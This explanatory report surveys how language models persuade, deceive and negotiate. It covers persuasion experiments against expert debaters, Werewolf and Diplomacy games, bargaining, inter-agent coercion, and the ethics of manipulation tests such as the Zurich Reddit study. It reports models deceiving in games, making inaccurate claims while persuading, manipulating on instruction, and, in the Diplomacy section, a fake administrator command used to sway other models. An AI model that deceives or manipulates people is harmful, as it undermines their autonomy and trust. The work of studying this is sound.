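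In the experiments with 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, prompt, personal information and persuasion training had an effect of 15.9 percentage points. These older models, with everything tuned for persuasion, therefore did slightly better than the models of late 2025 did on average with a good prompt alone. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average, so it doesn't explain most of that advantage.

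Technical progress over a similar period was far more dramatic. Chen and colleagues cite Epoch AI figures showing that the best models' scores rose from 1% to 41% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, and from 54% to 93% on graduate-level science questions, between June 2024 and December 2025. Test scores and changes of opinion have no common unit, so the figures don't establish that persuasion improved more slowly. There may also be a limit to how far people will move in one conversation, however skilled the persuader. But someone who followed only the technical scores would probably have expected a larger change in persuasion than the experiments found.

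Other evidence favours a closer link with capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment on nine controversial topics in which general capability correlated strongly with persuasive success. Advanced reasoning models did best, while some weaker models pushed opinion in the wrong direction. In the newer experiments on British issues, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive of the six models, which fits this pattern if it is counted among the most capable of them. But Claude models had also come first in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, so something about how Anthropic trains its models could explain all three results equally well.

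The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gains from size as modest beside those from post-training. Its assessment rests on the experiments with 707 issues, which the Institute helped to run, so it isn't separate evidence. Whether size or post-training matters more depends on which models one compares. Among the open models with identical chat training, the largest used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, and the fitted line rises by 6.8 pp between them. That is about twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, and more than twice what the reward model added to Llama 3.1 8B. Over the full range of models, size therefore matters more than any single change in training that the researchers tested, but differences in training and prompting matter more among leading models, which are closer in size.

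The two explanations are therefore compatible, and together they make it harder for a developer to infer weak persuasion from technical failure. On the fitted lines, compute would have to fall by a factor of roughly 200 to 500 from GPT-4o's level to halve the persuasive effect of its August 2024 version. Hard technical tests stop distinguishing between models long before compute falls that far. Every model in the experiments with 707 issues would presumably have failed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network, which no model completed until 2026. The test would not have distinguished a half-billion-parameter model from the version of GPT-4o that moved opinion by nearly 12 percentage points.

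## Why language models persuade well in text

Whether technical weakness limits persuasion depends on which abilities models use to change people's minds. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on British political issues in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with expert human persuaders, then removed some of the models' advantages.

### Models against experts

The four experiments consisted of 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the people being persuaded discussed a policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, with a model or a human stranger. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had.

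They recruited four groups of human persuaders. The first was a random sample of 132 laypeople. The second was 87 of the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 laypeople. The third was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The fourth was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in each group except the first won £1,000.

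| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | The models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

Skill helps people persuade, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of the random laypeople. But the models' lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over the random laypeople. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 percentage points, 4.0 points below the models' average. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

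Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, names Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 as the strongest persuaders, ahead of GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Opus 4.1 came out months before GPT-5.4, so the newer model wasn't always the better persuader. The first two experiments took place mostly in late 2025 and the third in spring 2026, when newer models were available, yet their estimates didn't differ meaningfully. Half a year of technical progress doesn't seem to have made models much more persuasive, though this comparison is rough and a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

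In September 2026, about ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third, the researchers asked the persuadees for their opinions again. The models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects faded too. In the earlier experiments, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect had remained after one month, so opinions probably continue to drift back well after that. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, though people who use a chatbot every day could have many of them.

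### Slowing the models down

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds each time, while the models wrote 294 words and began replying in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the models.

The researchers first coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the model that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person and what the model would have written at any point. After the coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the models still beat them by 4.1 points.

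The researchers then restricted the models to about 51 words per reply and made them wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The models' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations with the restricted models lasted as many turns as before, so people quitting early doesn't explain the lost lead. Multiplying words per reply by turns suggests that an unrestricted model wrote roughly 1,900 words in a conversation, while a restricted model and a coached debater each wrote about 300.

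Longer replies contain more claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restriction cut this to about 12. Persuadees' ratings were consistent with this. Their scores for the strength of the arguments and for how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points out of 100, while their scores for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by about half as much. They found the restricted models more humanlike. The models' lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, as one would expect if information accounted for much of their persuasiveness.

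Across all groups of people and models in the first two experiments, the logarithm of claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. At the same claim density, models and people didn't differ significantly in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the models' advantage comes from delivering a lot of information quickly.

The restriction reduced length, speed and claim density together, so it can't show which mattered most. The coaching results also suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the coached debaters were making fewer than five claims per conversation. The restricted models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. Either the debaters made more persuasive claims, or they made up for having fewer in some other way.

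The chat platform also made things harder for the people. It blocked copying and pasting to stop them from using AI, and it didn't let them start typing until their partner had replied. A campaigner who could paste in prepared paragraphs might close part of the gap. So the size of the models' lead depends partly on the platform, but the tie under restriction is still good evidence that the lead doesn't come from better judgement about what to say.

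### More claims and less accuracy

The experiments with 707 issues had already linked persuasion to information. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions in them, and the information prompt worked best. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than a basic instruction to be persuasive. These were moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on attentive listening and the exchange of personal experiences.

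Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect 0.30 percentage points larger. Across all the conditions the researchers tested, including different models and kinds of training, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Among models that companies had post-trained, it accounted for 75%.

The gain per claim can't be 0.30 pp everywhere. At that rate, cutting a model from 37 claims to 12 should have reduced its persuasive effect by 7.5 pp, but in the contest with the debaters the effect fell by about 4.2 pp. This suggests that later claims add less than earlier ones. The effect of the reward model, which improved open models by picking their most promising replies, is harder to explain. It raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 pp but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 pp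 at the same rate. It may have favoured better claims, or something other than claims.

The extra information was often wrong. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell in the same way. The newer version of GPT-4o, which was more persuasive than the older one, was also about 13 percentage points less accurate.

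This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. In one experiment, a large Llama model told to make things up became no more persuasive. But the instruction increased its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment was a weak test of whether false claims persuade better.

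Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who argues that persuasion by facts is good news about human reasonableness. He has a point, since people who respond to evidence are harder to move with empty rhetoric. But they also need a way to check the evidence, and nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. In the contest with human experts, some models were more accurate than the experts and others were far less accurate, so people's protection from false claims depended heavily on which model they got.

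### When asking for facts backfires

In Chen and colleagues' American experiments, the same information prompt made both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 less persuasive. GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 pp, a drop of more than two and a half standard errors. The other three models in the August experiment did slightly better with the prompt, but by amounts that could be chance. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had benefited most from the prompt in the British experiments, so OpenAI's models don't respond badly to it in general.

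To find out why, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten persuasion strategies. Opinions changed no more in conversations with more sources and numbers, but they changed much more when the model urged the person to do something, such as sign a petition. Each extra point on that rating was associated with a further shift of 0.38 on the five-point opinion scale. GPT-5 used this strategy unusually often when it had only the plain prompt, which may explain why it did so well without the information prompt. Rebutting the person's arguments was associated with smaller shifts.

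These ratings don't establish what caused the shifts, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A model may suggest signing a petition only once someone has started to agree, which would make calls to action look more effective than they are. It may also give more statistics to a stubborn sceptic than to someone who is easily convinced, which would make evidence look less effective than it is. The experiments also covered only two issues.

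The restriction experiment deserves more weight because the researchers assigned the restriction at random and it removed the models' entire lead over the debaters. But the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 show that asking for more facts can make a model less persuasive. For a developer whose model fails hacking tests, the disagreement matters less than it might seem, because a model can supply facts, urge action and avoid arguments without being able to break into a computer.

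### The abilities a model needs

To persuade people in these experiments, a model had to identify which side to argue, produce many relevant claims, state them clearly and answer objections for about six turns. It didn't have to write code, use tools or follow a plan for more than about 15 minutes.

Any language model running on suitable hardware can write 300 words far faster than a person, and small models are usually faster than large ones. A model therefore has this advantage over people even if it is bad at hacking. Speed alone doesn't make a model persuasive, though, since the smallest models in the earlier experiments had little effect.

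Gaps in knowledge could limit a model's persuasiveness more than other technical weaknesses. A model with no information about pensions will have difficulty producing a dozen relevant claims about them. Tests of general knowledge should therefore be more informative about persuasion than tests of hacking or autonomous work. Biology tests also partly measure recall, but of specialised facts that are no use in an argument about the monarchy. A model connected to a search engine could look up missing facts.

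Even poor knowledge may limit persuasion less than one would hope, because people responded to claims whether or not the claims were accurate. A model that invents plausible claims where it lacks knowledge can still make many of them. Among models with identical chat training, larger ones made more accurate claims. But in one of the British experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

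Broad knowledge and clear writing both improve with general capability, so persuasiveness can still correlate with technical skill even if a persuasive conversation doesn't require that skill.

### Pressure, trust and speech

In the three opinion experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to persuade by providing information. The results therefore don't show how well models can frighten people, make them feel guilty or wear them down. Those methods may depend on other abilities, such as long-range planning if the model tries to persuade someone over months.

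The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. The models persuaded better than strangers, but they may not persuade better than a friend or trusted colleague, who may need only one sentence to change someone's mind. The experiments didn't test how persuasive a model is to someone who already trusts it, as a person might after relying on it for a year.

Speech could reduce the models' advantage. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a reply of 294 words would take about two minutes to say, and few listeners would sit through several of those. A phone call would limit how much a model could say, much as the experiment that produced a tie did. But a person on the phone wouldn't have to type, and tone of voice would matter, so either the person or the model could turn out to be more persuasive.

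The researchers paid the people being persuaded to take part. Without payment, most people don't want to discuss the state pension age for 14 minutes, and a persuader who relies on writing a lot is much less effective when the other person stops reading after the first paragraph. Brief exchanges may favour models less, or favour a different skill.

### From opinions to actions

The explanation based on claim density may apply only to opinions, and not to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which models changed opinions and also got people to sign real petitions or give money to charity. The models' effects on opinions didn't correlate with their effects on actions. Providing information increased the effect on opinions, but there was no evidence that it increased the effect on actions.

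The fourth experiment with human experts measured actions directly. Eighteen canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had collected more than £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, the person being persuaded could donate any part of a £1 bonus. In the first version of the paper, the model raised 10.8 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did, or about 11p more per person. In the revised version, the difference is 14.7 percentage points, and the model was more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

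This time the researchers told the model to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, because Tappin and others had found that such information can lead people to act. The model was still using knowledge, but for a narrower purpose. Persuadees also rated it higher than the canvassers on six other techniques it hadn't been told to use. Two of the largest differences were in helping people plan how they would give and in building up from small commitments to larger ones. These ratings suggest that the model could do more than recite facts, but they don't prove that it used all of those techniques well, because someone who liked the conversation may have rated everything about it highly.

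The stake was only £1, which the researchers had just handed over, so the result may not carry over to someone's savings or vote. When the persuadees received another £1 several months later, the model no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. But fading matters less for a single act than for an opinion, because a person who has sent money to a fraudster or given away a password can't undo it by changing their mind the following month.

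## Negotiation, deception and other strategic social skills

In the experiments on opinions and donations, the people talking to the models could object or say no, but they weren't trying to mislead the model or get something out of it. A rival in a negotiation or a game of bluff may do both. To do well, a model has to work out what others know and want, remember what each has said, and plan several turns ahead. Long hacking and software tasks also require planning and memory, so a link with technical ability is more plausible here than in persuading someone in a conversation about pensions.

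### Social deduction games

In a social deduction game, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the werewolves kill a villager each night, and the next day the survivors discuss who is guilty and vote someone out. Among Us adds a map and jobs to do. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play Among Us in games with five crewmates and two impostors. The crewmates win by finishing their jobs or eliminating both impostors, and the impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until time runs out. The models received the rules but no hints on how to deceive.

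The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models and rated each model separately as impostor and as crewmate. They used the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 200 points higher should win about 76% of the time. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the others, but smaller and non-reasoning models were about as good at catching impostors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which deceived well in this game, was also one of the best coding models of early 2025.

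An impostor can also win by moving around the map cleverly and killing at the right moment. About 77% of the actions in the games weren't speech. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed another 1,100 games and found that impostors mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and that deception rarely improved their chances of winning. The reasoning models may therefore have won largely by planning better.

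Werewolf depends more on talk than games played on a map do. In Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, seven models played it against one another. The Decoder reports that GPT-5, one of the strongest models on technical tasks at the time, won 96.7% of its games. When it played a werewolf, its manipulation rate stayed at 93% over the first two days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 60% to 44%. The same models can also lead in very different games. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in chess, poker and Werewolf on Google's Game Arena, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

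A simpler version of Mafia gave less tidy results. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced the game to one discussion in which a mafioso and a detective who knows the mafioso's identity each try to convince a villager. Over 14,000 games with ten models, the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, roughly followed

> log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*).

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. A model's success at lying therefore depends partly on its listener. If *m* exceeds *d* by 1, the mafioso wins 73% of the time when *v* is 1, but only 50% when *v* is 0, because the villager then votes at random.

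Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, with 85.7% of its votes correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got 50.6% right, worse than two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In one game it wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest her. But Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model in the August 2025 experiment on American political issues, so a good persuader can be very bad at spotting a liar. Grok 3 Mini is a reasoning model and good at mathematics, so its success is weaker evidence against a link between spotting liars and technical skill than its small size suggests.

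### Different games, different rankings

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models in every role of 22 games. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, so none was among the strongest of 2026. Their ratings in hidden-role games, such as Werewolf, correlated at 0.81 with scores on MMLU-Pro and 0.76 with those on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. For economic games, which included bargaining and trading cards, the correlations were close to zero.

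With ten models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.37 to 0.95 for a measured correlation of 0.81, and about −0.6 to 0.6 for a correlation of zero. The link in hidden-role games is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link in economic games.

Keeping a secret, which most deception requires, was less closely linked to general knowledge. He and colleagues measured how often models gave away a secret word or location in two of the games. Models' success at keeping the secret correlated at 0.34 to 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but at 0.85 or more with one theory-of-mind question test. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models don't consistently do better on theory-of-mind tests.

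Some individual results are odd. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games, including one about bluffing past an inspector. Gemma3-4B ranked third in the bluffing games, while the much larger Gemma3-27B ranked last. Each model played only about 54 rounds of most games, so luck probably explains some of this. GPT-5-mini, one of the two best models overall, accepted 81% of the bargaining offers that gave it less than half the tokens. It may have been too agreeable to hold out for more, which a technical test wouldn't show.

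### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to control Europe. Before each move they exchange messages and form alliances, which they are free to break. Meta's Cicero played at a human level in 2022 by combining a language model of only 2.7 billion parameters with separate planning algorithms. Meta had trained it extensively on human games. Cicero shows that a specialised system can do well at a demanding social game without the general technical skill needed for hacking or laboratory work.

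*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy, not better communication. Cicero's success therefore doesn't show that persuasive talk was enough to win.

Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose models play Diplomacy without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of the same small model. Larger models scored higher on average, and the scores correlated at 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. That suggests success in the game is linked to a model's general quality, though the votes don't measure technical skill in particular.

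Negotiation can also erase an advantage in planning. When players couldn't send messages, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scoring system. When they could, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take territory from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) similarly found that o1, an earlier reasoning model, did worse when players could negotiate. DeepSeek R1 showed no significant decline.

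### Bargaining over real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested negotiation by having Claude models buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The models haggled with one another without human help. In two of the four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

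For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair, which suggests that people may not notice when a better negotiator is costing them money. Opus is also better at technical work, but a comparison of two models can't show which of its abilities helped.

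Comparisons of more models give mixed results. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger Qwen models got better deals, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and negotiating performance. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) directly compared models' results in a buying and selling game with their scores in coding, mathematics and science. Models that did well on those tests generally negotiated better, but not always. The models it tested are now old.

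*GENSTRAT* (2026) suggests that strategic ability is partly distinct from general capability. Ten models' earnings in contract negotiations correlated at 0.82 with their places on a leaderboard of strategic reasoning. Across six games, results matched that leaderboard much more closely than a leaderboard of general capability. Claude Fable 5.1 had the third-highest capability score in the comparison of nine persuasion tests but came fifth for strategic reasoning.

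Giving a model more time to reason may not get it a larger share of the gains either. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 reach deals faster, in 2.53 rounds instead of 2.95, but didn't change how the two sides divided them. The split would also stay the same if both negotiators had improved equally, so this doesn't show that reasoning is useless against a weaker opponent.

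### Role-played goals

SOTOPIA covers less formal situations. Two models play characters with private goals that may conflict, and a language model rates each character from 0 to 10 on how well it achieves its goal. *SDPO* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's ratings of goal achievement closely match human ones.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) provides some of the best evidence that reasoning models don't always outperform other models at social tasks. It compared DeepSeek's R1 and V3, along with two OpenAI models, with GPT-4o always playing the other character. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3 and trained it to reason at length, which greatly improved its mathematics and coding.

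| Model | Trained to reason at length | All SOTOPIA tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.14 | 6.69 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 7.92 | 6.20 |
| GPT-4o | No | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.09 | 6.65 |

The differences are small. GPT-4o may have benefited from talking to a copy of itself, but that wouldn't explain why R1 did worse than V3. *SAVOIR* (2026) suggests that long analysis may interfere with the quick, intuitive responses that social situations require. All four models are from 2024 or early 2025, so newer reasoning models may not have this weakness.

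### Persuasion, deception and coercion between models

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested recent models in workplace settings instead of games. They define persuasion as influence without lies or threats, and test it separately from deception and coercion (threats and penalties). When one model had to approve another's proposals, all three methods increased approval on average, and deception worked best.

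In another setting, two models negotiated a meeting time for their users. A model told to negotiate fairly got the time it was negotiating for in only 2.7% of conversations. The table shows the results when the researchers told it to use one of the three methods.

| Method | Got its preferred time | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |

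The coercion conversations allowed fewer turns, which may explain some of the failures to agree. Many of the other failures happened because Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a compromise and the model trying to influence it kept demanding more. A model that pushes hard can therefore look clumsy against a counterpart that seeks compromise, even if it would look skilled against one that gives in.

Smith and colleagues found no clear ranking of models by persuasive ability, because the order changed with the setting. When told to steer another model's research in an unproductive direction, Grok 4.1 Fast, a light model built for speed, had a large effect, while GPT-5.4 had little or none. GPT-5.4 would have ranked higher on technical ability. Willingness may explain some of the difference, since models varied widely in which methods they agreed to use.

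### Shared planning and specialised training

Technical tasks and strategic social skills both draw on planning, and this overlap matters most in long games such as Werewolf, where a player that forgets its own lies will get caught. Training on code may also help. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that including code in a model's initial training greatly improved its strategic play in one set of ten games. A developer whose model fails long autonomous tasks therefore has some reason to expect it to deceive poorly in a long game, but much less reason to expect it to haggle badly.

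Even when game results follow technical ability, social skill may not be the cause. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games, the software rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, so a model could do worse just by getting the format or the rules wrong. A more aggressive prompt raised one small model's wins from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a few error-prone models skewed the results for a version of Mafia. Following formal instructions well helps a model in all of these games, and it also helps with software.

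In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 15 researchers rate how much each of ten games depends on six abilities, with planning and social reasoning rated separately. Combining these ratings with a model's results gives some idea of its strengths, though it can't establish which ability led to a particular win.

Specialised systems show that a program can negotiate well without broad technical ability. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), nine language models played against two purpose-built negotiating programs that didn't use a language model. The language models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter language model to negotiate. Teaching the model to infer what the other side wanted and anticipate its next move improved it further. A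 small model trained this way could bargain well even if it failed every hacking test.

### Opponents that aren't people

A model's success at persuading other models is weak evidence that it can persuade people. In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. One tactic was a fake administrator's command telling the other players to reply "Yes, my liege". It worked about as often as the best ordinary strategy and shifted allegiances more than twice as far, but few people would fall for it. Reasoned argument had little success on the models, whereas information had worked well on British adults.

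*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared Mafia games played by language models with games played by people and found that the mafia were harder to identify in the models' games. But the judge trying to identify them was another language model, so a person reading the same conversations might have found them more easily.

Cicero competed against people, and so did GRAIL, a system that plays the deduction game Avalon by combining a small language model with a separate calculation of who is probably on which side. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) reports that GRAIL won 67% of its games against novices. GRAIL plays only for the good side, so this result reflects its ability to catch liars and doesn't show that it could deceive anyone.

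## Limits on measuring manipulation with people

Evaluators can test hacking realistically without hurting anyone by building a disposable network for the model to attack. A realistic test of manipulation needs a person who believes the conversation is real and has something to lose, so a model that succeeds harms that person. Evaluators therefore run milder tests or none at all. A developer with many results on hacking and few on manipulation may then be tempted to judge the model's ability to manipulate people from its hacking results.

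### What research ethics rules out

Researchers normally need approval from a review board to experiment on people. The board weighs the risks to participants against the value of what the researchers might learn. It generally expects researchers to get informed consent, keep any harm small, protect vulnerable people and explain any deception afterwards. Each of these requirements changes what a manipulation test measures.

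People who consent to an experiment know they are in one, and nobody knows whether this makes the model look more or less persuasive overall. Some will be more suspicious than usual, which makes the model look less persuasive. Others will read every message carefully because someone is paying them to, or will guess what the researchers want and go along with it, which makes the model look more persuasive.

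Researchers can hide the purpose of an experiment behind a cover story if they tell participants the truth at the end, which is called debriefing. But people who have just learned that an investment fund doesn't exist won't invest in it later. The experiment can therefore show only what people do in the few minutes before the debriefing, not how long a false belief would have lasted or what it would have led them to do.

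The most important limit is that researchers can't ethically cause people significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, write that inducing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, and cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics. But the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers therefore look for small changes that might indicate such harm.

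Many experiments avoid the problem by testing persuasion that would do people good. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which models encouraged people to get vaccinated, stop smoking or eat less meat. Some of the experiments it covers used propaganda or invented statistics, but the outcome was a change of opinion, which researchers can correct more easily than the loss of someone's savings.

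Fraudsters look for people who are lonely, grieving or confused, and these are the people a review board is most likely to keep out of an experiment. Suppose 2% of the population is vulnerable to a trick used by a language model and falls for it 5% of the time, while everyone else never does. The model would succeed with one person in a thousand. An experiment that excluded the vulnerable 2% would find no successes, however many people took part.

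### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of alert, paid participants by experimenting on forum users without telling them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a delta to any reply that makes them reconsider, so the forum has its own measure of persuasion.

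*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of their early results, describes three versions of the treatment. In one, the models received only the post. In another, a separate model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, the researchers used a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. In all three, the system wrote 16 replies and another model chose the best one. A researcher read each chosen reply to check that it was harmless. An account posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes, so that the speed wouldn't look suspicious or give the models an advantage.

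The personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, those based only on the post 17%, and those from the fine-tuned model 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary human comments. The researchers reported that no user ever raised the concern that an AI had written the comments, which they could hardly have learned from people who had agreed to take part.

Those numbers give only a rough comparison with humans. Human commenters chose which posts to answer, and many probably wrote in a hurry, while the models' comments were the best of 16. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If unpersuaded posters deleted their posts more often, the success rates are too high. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8%, presumably because this total includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts. People also lose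 nothing by giving a delta, and everyone who could award one had asked for counterarguments.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that telling people would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it.

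Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen and denied that deceiving people without consent was low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about damage to the forum, since its members can no longer trust that they are arguing with people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users. Ho (2025) reported that Reddit called the experiment “improper and highly unethical”. According to Swissinfo, a data protection official was concerned about the apparent profiling of users.

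In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gives four conditions under which research without consent is acceptable. The risks must be no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, the knowledge must justify the research, and the researchers must tell people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs permission from whoever looks after it, as a study in a school needs the school's, so Hurst would have required the moderators' permission. She thinks that pretending to be a trauma therapist probably made the experiment more than low-risk, but admits that she might not have foreseen this if she had been on the committee. Any board that reviews such an experiment has this difficulty, because it approves the procedure before the model writes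 anything.

The university formally warned the lead researcher. It told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk. But the researchers then decided not to publish, according to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The ethics committee's recommendations weren't legally binding, and Retraction Watch reported that the researchers hadn't followed them. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants to consult online communities before such experiments.

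Even though its participants hadn't consented, the experiment didn't test serious harm. It measured whether people in a debating forum changed their opinions, and a researcher screened every comment. Skipping consent made the experiment more realistic, but the stakes were still low, which was the main source of unrealism.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

King (2026) announced Google DeepMind's much larger study on 26 March in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*. For the study, Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India through crowd-working platforms, and ran experiments on public policy, finance and health in each country.

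About a third of the participants read the one-sided information cards, and the rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro. For half of this second group, the researchers told the model to pursue its hidden goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. For the other half, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

In the policy experiments, participants discussed questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. They could then agree to sign a petition and give part of a bonus, $3 in the United States, to a non-profit organisation. In the finance experiments, participants who believed they were testing an investment platform divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then stake a further $1 bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, participants compared two supplements,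 one stronger and one with fewer risks, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

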